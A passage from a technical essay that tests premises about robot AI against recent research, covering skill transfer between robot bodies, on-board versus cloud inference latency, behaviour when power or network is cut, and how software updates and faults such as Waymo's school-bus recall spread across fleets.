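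Pooling data from different robots often improved policies, but it was hard to tell why. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) note in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* that a policy might learn movements from other robots, or might just become used to more rooms and camera angles. Pooling can also make a policy worse than one trained only on the same amount of target-robot data, which He and Xu call negative transfer. This may happen, for example, because a model learns to recognise which dataset an image resembles instead of learning the task.

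One remedy is a shared command format in which the policy specifies where the gripper should go and each robot's own software works out the joint angles. This hides the differences between arms, but Ai, Christensen and Su object that it assumes only the gripper's path matters, which fails when a task needs the whole body or a particular response to force. In Physical Intelligence's earlier models, gripper commands gave no noticeable advantage over joint commands, and the company used joint commands for its transfer tests.

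*Being-H0.5* uses a more flexible command format, with a fixed list of slots that each have one meaning, such as an arm joint, a finger joint or the movement of the base. A robot uses only the slots that match its parts. Two robots with the same arm but different hands share the arm's slots, so training on one also adjusts the weights that move the other's arm.

### A new task on a robot the model knows

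*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), from Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team, tests whether skills transfer between three robots: the two-armed tabletop ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms, and Apptronik's humanoid Apollo. One set of weights controls all three without extra training for any of them. The team tested each robot on tasks recorded only on another robot. It compared versions of the model on the same real robots, switching between versions to even out changes in conditions.

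Versions trained on a single robot's data did poorly. The full model did much better, and completed tasks instead of just making progress on them. ALOHA could do tasks recorded only on the Franka arms, and vice versa. Apollo could also do tasks from ALOHA, although it is harder to control and its body is much less like ALOHA's.

The full model uses a training recipe called Motion Transfer. The report's method section gives its purpose, which is a common understanding of movements and their physical effects across robots, but doesn't explain how it works. The team's evidence for it is a comparison with a model that had the same three-robot data without the recipe:

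- ALOHA already had a large dataset. Adding the other robots' data did little by itself, and Motion Transfer made that data more useful.
- The Franka arms had a moderate amount. Both the added data and Motion Transfer helped.
- Apollo had very little. The other robots' data helped it most, but Motion Transfer added less.

A plausible reason for this pattern is that a robot with few recordings lacks even the most common movements, which almost any other robot can supply. A robot with many recordings already has those, so it needs more specific movements from the others, and these are harder to translate. The team suggests that alignment works less well when the bodies are very different. But Apollo has both the least data and the most unusual body, so three robots aren't enough to separate these explanations.

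Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on a more delicate task, folding laundry with two UR5e arms. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its folding data on light two-armed robots. The UR5e pair was among the least represented robots in the training data, and none of its recordings showed folding. Its heavy arms and imprecise grippers also make it hard to steer by remote control.

π0.7 had some help from a second model, which generates pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later from each camera. It makes new ones every four seconds, or sooner if the next step changes. Ai and colleagues found that these pictures improved the folding, probably because they show a grip and an arrangement of cloth that would suit the new arms.

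The policy folded a T-shirt successfully in 80% of attempts. The company also asked ten of its most experienced operators to fold one with the UR5e arms by remote control. They had an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never tried this task on this one. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. On a finer measure of progress through the task, the operators scored 90.9% and the policy scored 85.6%. The operators would presumably improve with practice on this task.

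π0.7 moved the UR5e differently from the way operators move the small robot. Those operators often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it, but π0.7 brought the UR5e's gripper straight down, which suits the way those arms stand. The difference was larger when it put a shirt in a bag. The small robot uses one arm to hold the bag open and the other to put the shirt in, while π0.7 used a single, taller UR5e arm. This is strategy-level transfer, though the policy may have learned how best to use the UR5e from recordings of it doing other tasks.

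Physical Intelligence's earlier models could transfer skills across smaller differences between robots. Even π0.5 could set a table well on another robot when the recordings of that task came from several kinds of robot. It did very poorly when skills had to transfer from the large UR5e pair to the small robot, while π0.6 still did well. On the shirt-bagging task, π0.7 did much better than both.

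Changing robots still lowers the success rate. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time at tasks it has trained on, but only 60–80% of the time at new tasks or at familiar tasks on a robot that never recorded them. They also admit that it is hard to know what is new to a model with so much training data. After π0.7 managed to use an air fryer without demonstrations of the task, a long search found two recordings of a robot closing one, and others in a public dataset.

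The results for *Being-H0.5* are weaker. The BeingBeyond team trained one set of weights on five robots, then gave Adam-U, the humanoid upper body, tasks recorded only on the other robots. These were turning over a parcel and scanning its label, putting objects in a drawer, and stacking blocks. The team reports only that Adam-U's success rate was above zero but lower than on trained tasks, and that its movements were less precise. Google DeepMind had reported the same kind of transfer the year before, although the BeingBeyond team believes its own evidence is the first from a VLA on real robots. The result matters more as a warning that π0.7's stronger results may not extend to hands with fingers. Adam-U has such hands, while π0.7's robots all have simple two-finger grippers.

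### A robot the model has never seen

In all of these tests, the model had already trained on the test robot doing something else. In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a policy could control an arm it had no recordings from. They trained the policy on about a million different simulated arms and tested it on other arms.

Software randomly chose each arm's joint arrangement, the length and mass of its parts, the strength of its motors and how far each joint could turn. It discarded 84.4% of the designs because parts of the arm ran into each other, and then 97.5% of the rest because they couldn't reach a set of sample grasps, which left about one design in 250. A planning program then tried tasks with each remaining arm in simulated rooms, and Fan and colleagues kept the attempts that succeeded, a little over a third. The finished dataset has 1,029,605 recordings from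 800,196 arms. The tasks are picking up an object, three versions of putting it somewhere, and opening and closing things.

OmniAct also receives a description of the arm. The description is a graph with a node for every joint and fingertip. Each node contains the part's position, the axis it moves along or around, its type and its current setting. To make the settings comparable between arms, Fan and colleagues convert each one to

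p = κ (q − c)

where q is the joint's current position, c is the middle of its range, and κ puts turning and sliding joints on similar scales. Zero therefore means "halfway" on every joint of every arm. The graph also records how many steps separate each pair of parts.

The positions are three-dimensional coordinates measured from each camera, so the policy can relate the position of the elbow to the cup in that camera's picture. The graph has 12 slots, and any empty ones come first, so the gripper is always last. The policy outputs a movement for each joint in the same order, and one for the gripper as a whole. It has 400 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as π0.7.

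The main test had 2,000 episodes in which both the arm and the room were new. The table shows success rates in percent, with a limit of 500 steps per attempt.

| Policy | What it knows about arms | All six tasks | The three tasks GPT-6 Astra attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | Adapted to the Franka arm | 14.7 | 8.0 |
| π0.5 | Adapted to the Franka arm | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose model | not tried | 41.1 |
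| UMI, all cameras | Same simulated arms, no graph | 57.9 | 60.1 |
| OmniAct | Simulated arms and the graph | 63.0 | 64.7 |

The gap between 63.0% and π0.5's 17.8% is not a fair comparison, since this version of π0.5 had adapted to a single arm. Most of its successes came from closing things, which it managed 69.2% of the time and which may need little more than a push. It picked up objects in only 1.9% of attempts, compared with 29.5% when it controlled a Franka arm in a related simulated test. This drop is still the strongest evidence for premise 2, because a skill learned on one body almost disappeared on others.

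UMI is a fairer comparison than π0.5 because Fan and colleagues trained it on the same recordings as OmniAct, but without the graph that describes the body. UMI was only 5.1 points behind OmniAct, so most of OmniAct's advantage over π0.5 in this test comes from its training data and little from the graph.

Fan and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, at its highest reasoning setting. It made a new plan every five steps. With twice as many steps, its success rate rose from 41.1% to 54.8%, still below OmniAct's 64.7%. They noticed that it kept retrying with different approaches. Their budget for running it was limited, and the margins of error imply only about 73 episodes, so the 41.1% could easily be ten points too high or too low.

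GPT-6 Astra lost to a small specialist but did four times as well as π0.5 on the same three tasks. Evidently, adapting a policy to one arm can tie its skills to that arm more closely than a general model's skills are tied to any arm. But a real arm, unlike a simulated one, often can't wait while a large model thinks.

### From simulated arms to real ones

Fan and colleagues then ran OmniAct on two real arms without training it on any real recordings. On a Franka arm, it completed 14 of 20 pick-and-place trials, as many as a version of MolmoAct2 specialised for the arm and one fewer than the best policy.

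The other arm was an OpenYAM, a light arm whose fine-tipped gripper was new to all the policies. OmniAct completed 13 of 20 trials. A version of MolmoAct2 that had trained on this kind of arm completed 7, and every other policy either completed none or was too unsafe or incompatible to run properly. With only 20 trials, OmniAct's true success rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Chance could explain its lead over MolmoAct2, but almost certainly not its lead over the policies that completed none.

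One of those policies, UMI with all cameras, had completed 11 of 20 trials on the Franka arm but none on the OpenYAM. The graph added only about five points in simulation, but on an unusual arm it seems to have determined whether a policy was usable.

OmniAct also changed how it reached for an object to suit the body. When Fan and colleagues placed an object at the edge of the Lite6's reach, the policy moved this short physical arm in from the side, with the gripper only about 20 degrees from the table. With the OpenYAM, which could reach the same spot easily, the policy took the object from above.

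### More kinds of body, or better-matched data?

OmniAct's results suggest that training on many kinds of body makes skills portable. Yang and colleagues found something different in March 2026. They gave π0.5 50 demonstrations on the target robot, none of which showed the exact test situation. They then added recordings from other robots, varying the content but not the amount.

More variety in camera positions and in the look of the scene raised success by an average of 17 points, but more variety in grippers and arms raised it only from 42% to 44%. When the bodies differed, paired data beat unpaired data by an average of 23 points. In paired data, two robots do the same task with the same objects in the same places, and software matches the two recordings moment by moment, much as the phone-packing fleet matched failures with successes.

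He and Xu's formula may explain why. Variety lowers d by making the new robot's images less surprising, but it doesn't show how one gripper's movements correspond to another's. Pairs of matched recordings, which Yang and colleagues call "data analogies", do show this.

On real robots, adding paired recordings raised the success rate by an average of 22.5 points compared with using a large unpaired dataset. In one test, policies trained only on BRIDGE, a public dataset, never put a toy strawberry in a pot on a different robot. With paired recordings added, they succeeded up to 75% of the time in a toy kitchen and 50% on a wooden table. For stacking blocks, which needs more precision, the success rate reached 65% in the kitchen and 40% on the table.

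In simulation, Yang and colleagues had recordings from only a few kinds of arm, which may explain why their results disagree with OmniAct's. Three arms are too few for a policy to learn how movement depends on arm length, but hundreds of thousands might be enough. When Fan and colleagues kept half of their training arms, success fell by 6.5 points, and when they kept an eighth, it fell by 26.8 points. Most arms had only one or two recordings, so removing arms also removed data, which may account for some of the loss. Ai, Christensen and Su cite a study of walking robots in which adding bodies helped policies generalise more than adding data from the same bodies.

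Yang and colleagues thought transfer without any data from the target robot was "impractically difficult". Eight months later, OmniAct achieved this for single arms and simple tasks. Pairing is still likely to be cheaper for a company that wants to move skills between two particular robots, because it needs dozens of matched recordings instead of hundreds of thousands of simulated arms.

### What does "unseen" mean?

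Some of the disagreement about transfer is over terminology. Ai, Christensen and Su argue that calling a robot "unseen" gives little indication of how hard the transfer was. They want researchers to state how the robot differs from those in training, how the policy controls it, and what information or data the policy receives from it. They also distinguish between pairing a known robot with a known task for the first time and using a robot that has supplied no data. In the first case, the model may already have learned from the robot's other tasks how its cameras, joints and motors behave.

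| Test | Training data from the test robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, three robots | Other tasks | Clearly better than with single-robot training |
| Ai and colleagues, folding shirts on the UR5e pair | Other tasks, relatively little | 80% |
| *Being-H0.5*, Adam-U | Other tasks | Low, but above zero |
| Yang and colleagues, strawberry in a pot | A few demonstrations | Up to 75% |
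| Fan and colleagues, simulated arms | None | 63.0% |
| Fan and colleagues, real OpenYAM | None | 13 of 20 trials |

The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because folding a shirt is much harder than moving an object across a table. Robots that supplied no data also vary greatly in how closely they resemble those that did. Fan and colleagues measured how far each real arm was from the most similar arm in OmniAct's training. The Franka had a closer match than most arms in the dataset have, so its shape was hardly new to OmniAct. The OpenYAM was further from its closest match than almost 99% of the dataset's arms are from theirs, and its reach of 76 centimetres was near the bottom of the range.

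Much of the evidence also lacks margins of error and independent replication. He and Xu graded one claim from each of 185 papers on all kinds of transfer in robotics. In 145 of the papers, the comparison isolated what had transferred, but only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied. They found no claim that an independent group had replicated. The OmniAct paper, which came out after that count, does report margins of error. The main results for Gemini Robotics 1.5 and π0.7 come from the companies that built the models.

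### How far the body still confines a skill

Premise 2 largely holds for a policy that developers have adapted to one kind of arm, as π0.5's 1.9% success rate at picking things up shows. It is mostly false for policies trained on many kinds of arm and not then specialised in one, at least when the arms have two-finger grippers. A new body makes these policies' skills less reliable, but developers don't have to start again with each design. The choice of training data is largely what confines a skill to one kind of body, and a developer can change that data without changing the robot.

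A skill that depends on ten fingers or on balance may still transfer poorly to a different kind of body. Motion Transfer helped the humanoid least, Adam-U rarely succeeded, and Fan and colleagues leave two-armed robots and humanoids as an open question. Training also can't give an arm a longer reach or a stronger motor, but that limits what one robot can do without preventing the skill from transferring to others.

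Skills can also move to a more dangerous body. Ai and colleagues see a practical advantage in teaching tasks on light, cheap arms that people can steer easily, then running them on industrial arms, which carry heavier loads but make demonstrations expensive. The small arm's weakness limits the harm it can do while it learns, but the industrial arm lacks that protection when it runs the same skill.

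## Does the computing that controls a robot happen inside it?

The fleet of 96 robots ran its policies on servers, so it is a counterexample to premise 3, which assumes that every robot must carry the computer that runs its policy. But the fleet had a dedicated line to its servers, which few kitchens or building sites have. If a robot does have to carry that computer, even a skill that moves easily between bodies could depend on the robot's hardware.

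The low-level controller has to run on the robot because it corrects the motors many times a second, and network delays would be too long. It needs little processing power. The policy, and any planner above it, can run elsewhere if their outputs reach the robot soon enough.

### Chips on the robot and chips elsewhere

Nvidia's Jetson Thor, one of the most advanced chips for on-board inference, has 128 gigabytes of memory and uses 40 to 130 watts. An edge server can be an ordinary desktop computer with a gaming card such as the Nvidia RTX 4090. That card can draw 450 watts, a heavy load for a robot's battery. Cloud inference uses data-centre chips such as Nvidia's B100.

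These chips differ most in how fast they can read memory. A chip has to read a model's weights to produce an output. For each action chunk, it reads the weights of the part of π0 that generates movement ten times, because that part refines the movement in ten rounds. Thor reads about 270 gigabytes a second, the RTX 4090 about 1,000 and the B100 about 8,000. Thor is slower because it uses a type of memory that saves power. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) calculate that memory speed limits how fast every part of π0 runs on Thor, but only the movement part on the other chips.

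### How long a reply takes

Jiang and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, published a calculator called VLA-Perf in February 2026. It adds up the time that each part of the model takes and the time that each transfer of data takes:

T_total = Σ T_model + Σ T_transfer

T_transfer = network delay + bytes / bandwidth

Each part of the model is a sequence of operations. For each operation, the calculator works out how long the arithmetic would take at the chip's top speed and how long the memory reads would take, and uses the longer of the two.

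Suppose a robot sends three colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, with one byte each for red, green and blue. The images total 3 × 224 × 224 × 3 = 451,584 bytes, or about 0.45 megabytes. At 1 gigabit per second, they take about 3.6 milliseconds to send, plus the network delay. At 20 megabits per second, roughly the upload speed of a 4G phone connection, they take 180 milliseconds. A reply containing fifty actions for a two-armed robot with 14 joints is only 1.4 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so upload speed matters far more than download speed.

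Judging by the times Jiang and colleagues report, compressing the images cuts each request to about 46 kilobytes, a tenth of the raw size. The table shows their estimates of the time between a robot taking a picture and getting its new actions, for π0 with three cameras. The RTX 4090 figure comes from putting their inputs into their formula.

| Where the policy runs | Chip | Connection | Milliseconds |
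|---|---|---|---|
| On the robot | Jetson Thor | None | 52.6 |
| Nearby server | RTX 4090 | WiFi 7 | about 36 |
| Nearby server | B100 | WiFi 7 | 8.4 |
| Nearby server | B100 | 5G | 27.8 |
| Nearby server | B100 | 4G | 73.0 |
| Data centre | B100 | Wired, short delay | 23.4 |
| Data centre | B100 | 4G, long delay | 273.4 |

A gaming card connected over WiFi is therefore faster than the chip inside the robot. On-board inference is faster when the connection is 4G or slower, or when the data centre is far away. Over 5G, the B100 is faster than Thor only if the images are compressed. With raw images, it would need about 68 milliseconds, and Thor would be faster.

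The estimates are optimistic because the calculator assumes that every operation runs at the chip's theoretical limit. Jiang and colleagues compared them with another group's measurements of π0 on an RTX 4090, and the measured times were 21% to 36% longer. They checked only that chip, without a network. The predicted gap between Thor and the RTX 4090 over WiFi is only 16 milliseconds, which poor WiFi could eliminate. *VLA-ULAP* (Cao, Oi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which sending a single image over WiFi took tens of milliseconds.

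The gap widens again when the software hasn't been tuned. Cao and colleagues also cite untuned times for π0.5, a later and somewhat larger model, which took 76 milliseconds on the RTX 4090 and 458 on Thor. The difference is almost 400 milliseconds, so the server is still much faster, even over mediocre WiFi. Remote inference therefore has a real advantage in practice, but it comes partly from how well developers have tuned their software for each chip.

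### Moving while the next reply is on its way

The robot can keep moving while it waits for new actions. Suppose it takes a new picture half a second into a one-second chunk of actions, and the reply takes a quarter of a second, as most did for the 96 robots. The new chunk arrives when the robot still has a quarter of a second of old actions left. It drops those and switches to the new ones without a visible pause.

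If the robot also sends new requests before earlier replies have arrived, even a bad connection can supply a steady stream of actions. In the worst case in the table, the robot would get 3.7 replies a second if it waited for each one before asking again, and 50.5 if it didn't. But each reply would still be based on a picture taken 273 milliseconds earlier, and Jiang and colleagues warn that old pictures may lead to worse actions.

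This matters most when something unexpected happens. If the robot sends a picture every P seconds, and L is the time in seconds from a picture to the new movement, the robot can take as long as P + L to react, because the event may come just after a picture. In the example, that is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 seconds, in which a cup sliding at one metre per second travels 75 centimetres. Sending pictures more often can reduce P almost to zero, but L remains, and a faster chip shortens only the part of L spent computing.

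How much delay a robot can tolerate therefore depends on its task. A robot picking up a towel from a table can wait for the servers because the towel stays still, but it has to respond faster if a child runs past. Jiang and colleagues limit their study to handling objects, and note that driving, drones and four-legged robots often need on-board inference more.

### How well policies run on board

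Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, measured on-board times for 18 open models on a Jetson Thor and a comparable AMD chip. They gave every model the same two camera images, joint positions and instruction. One model can generate actions in two ways, so they tested 19 configurations.

On Thor, one inference took from 77 milliseconds, for X-VLA, to 6.3 seconds, for VLA-0. Xu and colleagues divided each model's inference time by the number of actions it produced, and counted the model as fast enough if the result was under 50 milliseconds, the time their reference simulator takes to carry out one action. X-VLA produced 30 actions per inference, or one every 2.6 milliseconds. VLA-0 produced eight, or one about every 0.8 seconds. Ten of the 19 configurations were fast enough on Thor and nine on the AMD chip.

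A model can keep up with a robot by producing actions in long chunks and still react late. π0.5 spent less time per action than a model called VLA-Adapter, but each of its inferences took 4.4 times as long.

Model size explained only 9% of the variation in speed on Thor. VLA-0 has 3.8 billion parameters and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 has 3.1 billion, yet VLA-0 was 53 times slower because of how it generates actions. The time this stage takes is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the time per round. GR00T N1.7 refines a whole chunk of actions in a few rounds, while VLA-0 writes its actions as numbers, one piece of text at a time, and needs 208 rounds.

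That result and Jiang and colleagues' finding that time grows in proportion to size can both be true. Jiang and colleagues enlarged one design and kept its ten rounds, while Xu and colleagues compared different designs, none above eight billion parameters. A clever design can make up for a weak chip at the model sizes robots now use, but not at far larger ones. Jiang and colleagues estimate that a version of π0 with 16.7 billion parameters would run only 2.1 times a second on Thor, and that one with 81 billion wouldn't fit in its memory. A single B100 could run the 81-billion version 9.6 times a second.

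Better software can also make on-board inference much faster. Xu and colleagues cut π0.5's time on Thor from 318 to 44 milliseconds, mainly by merging many small operations into fewer large ones and storing the weights with fewer digits. The fastest software existed for only two of the 18 models, and only on the Nvidia chip. If it becomes available for other models, more operators will be able to choose on-board inference for its other advantages. Xu and colleagues mention that it avoids depending on unreliable wireless connections and sending away private camera images.

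### Splitting the work

A robot with a modest chip could run part of its policy and have a server run the rest. Jiang and colleagues used their calculator to test one such split, with the vision-language model on a server's B100 and the smaller movement part on the robot's Thor. This was always slower than running everything on the server, and usually slower than running everything on the robot. The movement part needs the vision-language model's intermediate results, which total about 15 megabytes, more than thirty times the size of the raw images. Downloading them takes 44 milliseconds over WiFi 7 and 258 milliseconds over 5G.

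Splitting between planning and movement works better, because a plan is small and stays valid for seconds. A sentence such as "pick up the peeler" takes only a few dozen bytes. Google DeepMind's planner hands steps to a separate VLA in this way, and the same split suits general-purpose models too large to run on any robot. *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports experiments in which such models controlled robot arms. The models had some ability to set joint movements directly, but did much better when they only chose where the gripper should go and conventional software worked out the path. They also handled timing poorly, proposing movements of similar size whether the robot had a short or a long time to carry them out. Pairing a slow planner in a data centre with a fast controller on the robot therefore gives each the work it does well.

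Cao and colleagues split the work by time instead. Their robot gets some action chunks from a large VLA in the cloud and produces the others itself, using a predictor with about 7.4 million parameters, roughly 1/400 the size of the VLA. The predictor uses the current camera images, the joint positions and the actions the robot has just carried out. It learns from human demonstrations or the VLA's own successful attempts, and training takes a few minutes on one graphics card. The two models alternate on a fixed schedule. In the tests on a real arm, the robot repeatedly took one chunk from the cloud and then three from the predictor.

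The small predictor took 20.7 milliseconds and 0.122 joules per prediction on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small, cheap chip. GR00T N1.7 took 289.3 milliseconds and 40.46 joules per inference on an RTX A6000, a workstation card. At two inferences a second, a robot carrying that card would use about 80 watts to run GR00T, compared with about a quarter of a watt for the small predictor on the Jetson.

The arm had to put a table-tennis ball in a bowl and a glue stick in a cup, with 75 trials per task. The predictor cut calls to the VLA per success by about 70%, and Cao and colleagues saw no loss in success, even with objects in places the training hadn't covered. In these trials the predictor ran on a Mac, and the researchers measured the Jetson's speed and energy use separately. The tasks were simple and the predictor had learned each of them in advance, so it can't replace a general policy on a new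 task.

They also tested how much late reactions hurt performance, using two simulated tasks with moving obstacles. The simulation kept running for three control steps while π0.5 computed, and the local predictor had no delay. π0.5 alone put two moka pots on a stove in 77.5% of attempts, and put a mug in a microwave and closed the door in 50%. When the predictor made half of the decisions, these rates rose by 11 and 15.5 percentage points, respectively. Speed may not explain the whole gain, because the predictor is also a second policy with its own skills. Still, adding a model hundreds of times smaller improved the results, which fits the idea that speed can matter more than sophistication when the scene is changing.

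### One pool of chips for many robots

If each robot has its own chip, the chip is often idle while the robot carries out the last chunk of actions. In *ROSA*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) propose that the robots in a factory share a pool of server chips instead. The robots send their requests over WiFi or cable to a gateway, which passes each one to a suitable chip. A chip can process several robots' requests together, so it reads the model's weights from memory only once for the whole group.

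Besides policies and planners, ROSA runs a safety model that checks camera images for danger and a monitor that assesses whether the task is going well. Each model has its own deadline. In one of the paper's examples, the safety model runs twice a second and must return a result within 500 milliseconds. A scheduler is designed to get as many useful actions as possible from the whole fleet without missing deadlines. It doesn't make each reply as fast as possible, because past a certain point a faster reply adds little to a robot's success.

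With eight Nvidia H200 chips and up to 64 simulated robots, ROSA produced up to 12 times as much work as a system that reserved chips for individual robots. Much of this gain comes from sharing, since eight chips reserved for one robot each would leave the other 56 robots without one. ROSA produced up to 2.4 times as much work as a shared pool without its scheduler, which is a fairer comparison. Jiang and colleagues also ran the system with one real arm. Nvidia sells both the server chips and the Jetson, so it earns money from either choice, though presumably more from server chips.

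Sharing also makes each robot's reactions depend on what the others are doing, because requests can queue. *ROSA* treats this as a scheduling problem, which other engineers have also begun to work on. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) presents Robion, which lets several policies share an edge server's chips. The paper also mentions Armory, a system meant to keep some robots from going without replies while others get them all, a problem that a robot with its own chip doesn't have.

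### Where companies run their models

Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a paid interface to its models in October 2026. A developer uploads recordings from a robot, trains a model further on the company's computers, and connects the robot to a gateway that runs the model. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows about two dozen applications, and most, "from Japan to Switzerland to deployments across the United States", ran in the cloud. In one, a two-armed robot from the start-up Almond smooths the edges of parts for robots like itself. Almond developed the robot's model through the interface in four days. The company acknowledges "network connectivity challenges for some".

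These examples, selected by a supplier, show that cloud inference has moved beyond laboratories with special network connections, but they don't show how often the robots succeeded. Like Physical Intelligence, Dream Labs sells cloud inference. Its *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) describes a model called Dream-1, available through a public interface from three dollars an hour. According to Dream Labs, a customer can connect a two-armed robot that the model has never controlled, and the robot can start work without further training.

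Figure, an American maker of humanoids, instead runs its Helix model on the robot, and its Figure 02 humanoid carries two Nvidia graphics chips. Jiang and colleagues use this robot to argue for moving the computing off the body. Its battery holds 2.25 kilowatt-hours and lasts about five hours, an average draw of 450 watts, and the two chips account for up to half of that. Removing them could at best double the time between charges, though the robot would need some of the saved energy for its radio. Figure evidently finds the power use acceptable, and the robot can keep working where there is no signal.

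Companies may run robot models on servers because of the models' size. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) describes a 62-billion-parameter model from Amazon's robotics laboratory that recognises objects, estimates distances and predicts how a scene will change. Amazon intends it as a base for systems that move and handle things. At two bytes per parameter, FAR-1's weights would take up 124 of Thor's 128 gigabytes of memory, leaving almost nothing for other software. They would fit easily if stored at lower precision.

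Amazon says FAR-1 can give a short answer to a new camera image in under 200 milliseconds. It can be this quick partly because it consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them at each step. If it used all its weights, Thor would need almost half a second just to read them once. The published figures don't show whether FAR-1 runs on robots or on servers, but a model this size is much easier to run on a server.

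Smaller models are also improving. In September 2026, the German company Black Forest Labs released a robot model with seven billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) reports a record success rate on a simulated test of robot control, with less than half the parameters of the previous best open model and up to four times its speed. The company says the strongest reasoning models plan well but remain "practically limited by latency and model size". Its own model would take up 14 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a Thor or a gaming graphics card.

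### When the connection fails

When the connection drops, a robot that relies on a server can still carry out the rest of its last action chunk. If each chunk covers one second and the robot takes a new one every half-second, it can continue for between half a second and a second, minus the time it normally waits for a reply. After that it has no actions left, and something on the robot has to determine what it does next.

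In Jiang and colleagues' system, the operator chooses in advance what the robot does if a reply from the server is late. It can stop, return to a safe position, resend the request, retry the task or call for a person. A small processor on the robot handles emergency stops and motor control, so the robot's first response doesn't depend on the server. Google DeepMind's smaller VLA addresses the same problem by running on the robot itself. Cao and colleagues' predictor could in principle cover a short delay too, but they designed it to reduce the number of calls and warn that it isn't a safety controller.

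Stopping is usually safe for an arm at a table. It is less safe for a humanoid mid-step, which has to keep balancing, or for a robot holding a pan of hot oil. Such robots need enough onboard computing to reach a safe state by themselves. This takes much less computing than running the whole policy, so it sets a minimum for what the robot has to carry but doesn't limit the model that controls it.

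### What stops when someone cuts the power?

Whether switching off the robot also switches off the AI, as Premise 3 implies, depends on where the policy runs. Cutting the robot's network connection has different effects from cutting its power.

| Where the policy runs | If someone cuts the robot's power | If someone cuts its network connection |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot | The robot and its copy of the model stop | The robot can carry on |
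| On a server | The robot stops, but the model keeps running for other robots | The robot soon runs out of actions and stops or falls back on a simpler controller |

A robot with on-board inference comes closest to the one the premise describes. Even then, its power switch stops only one copy of the weights, and many other robots may be running the same file. On-board inference also means that nobody can stop the robot by shutting down a server, so an operator who wants to be able to halt robots remotely might prefer cloud inference, even though it lets a larger model control them. People would have to deliberately isolate a machine to confine a model to it.

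A robot's battery and on-board chip limit what it can do in a mine, on a farm with poor reception, or wherever it has to react within a few hundredths of a second. A large remote model can still direct such a robot by sending it plans, as long as the robot has a connection some of the time. Distance limits how quickly the remote model can react through the robot's body, but not how large the model can be or how many other robots it can run.

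## How quickly can an update or a fault reach a whole fleet?

Premise 4, that a change, fault or switch-off affects only one machine, is weakest for software. Robots that run the same file share its errors, and whoever distributes the file can replace it on all of them.

### From a new version to every robot

To build a remote update, engineers put the new weights and any new code into one package with a version number. They then use a secret key to add a digital signature, which each robot checks with a matching public key. If anyone has altered the package since it was signed, the check fails and the robot does not install it. A valid signature shows who approved the package, but the package could still be unsafe.

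Engineers first test an update package in simulators, on recordings of past incidents and on a few machines of their own. Next they release it to a small part of the fleet and watch for problems. If none appear, they release it to the rest in batches. Many machines keep the old version in a second storage area, so they can roll back by restarting from it.

A small first release catches common faults much better than rare ones. Suppose a new version makes a robot fail on one day in a thousand. If ten robots try it for a week, that makes 70 robot-days, and the chance of seeing even one failure is

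1 − 0.999⁷⁰ ≈ 0.07

or 7%. In a fleet of a thousand, the same fault then appears about once a day.

Hosted inference, in which the robots' policy runs on a server, removes most of these steps because the robots install nothing. Once the provider changes the model on the server, each connected robot's next action chunk comes from the new model, even if the robots belong to different companies. The provider can still send only a small share of requests to the new model at first, or let customers stay on a fixed version. But the provider decides whether to do either, and a robot's owner may not notice the change.

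### Why a test of one version may not cover the next

Robotaxis are the best-documented robot fleets, partly because their operators have to report defects to regulators. Waymo, which runs the largest American fleet, reported to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that an update had introduced a fault (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out, when children may be crossing. The features had not caused this problem before the release.

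The fault came from the interaction between a new part of the software and an old one. Tests of the old part run before the new one was added would not have found it, and testing the new predictions alone might have missed it too. Developers therefore rerun their old tests on every version, but those tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident was on 22 September. The regulator opened its own inquiry on 17 October, according to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company corrected all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. The repair began 44 days after the first known incident but took only 12 days to complete. In the meantime, police issued 12 citations, though no car hit anyone. Government Technology quotes a statement in which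 a school district complained that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

Fleet learning makes the problem harder. A company that publishes a release every few weeks can test each one at length, but the ten-robot fleet described earlier received new weights after every 25 training steps, which is too often for anyone to run a full safety test each time. Perlo and colleagues warn that continuous learning challenges existing safety testing methods, which rely on the machine being sold being the same as the one that passed. An operator can get around this by training the learner continuously but sending only tested versions to robots in public places, although the fleet then improves more slowly.

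### Repairing thousands of cars at once

In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to the owners, who have to bring their cars to a garage, and some never do. Waymo owns its cars and can correct them remotely. It filed the school-bus recall on 10 December 2025, more than three weeks after repairing the last car. The table shows that recall and three later ones.

| Recall filed | Vehicles | Fault | Correction |
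|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | New software, 5–17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but didn't stop for floods on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive, 20 April 2026 |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | New software, 16–29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving; final fix still to come on 30 November |

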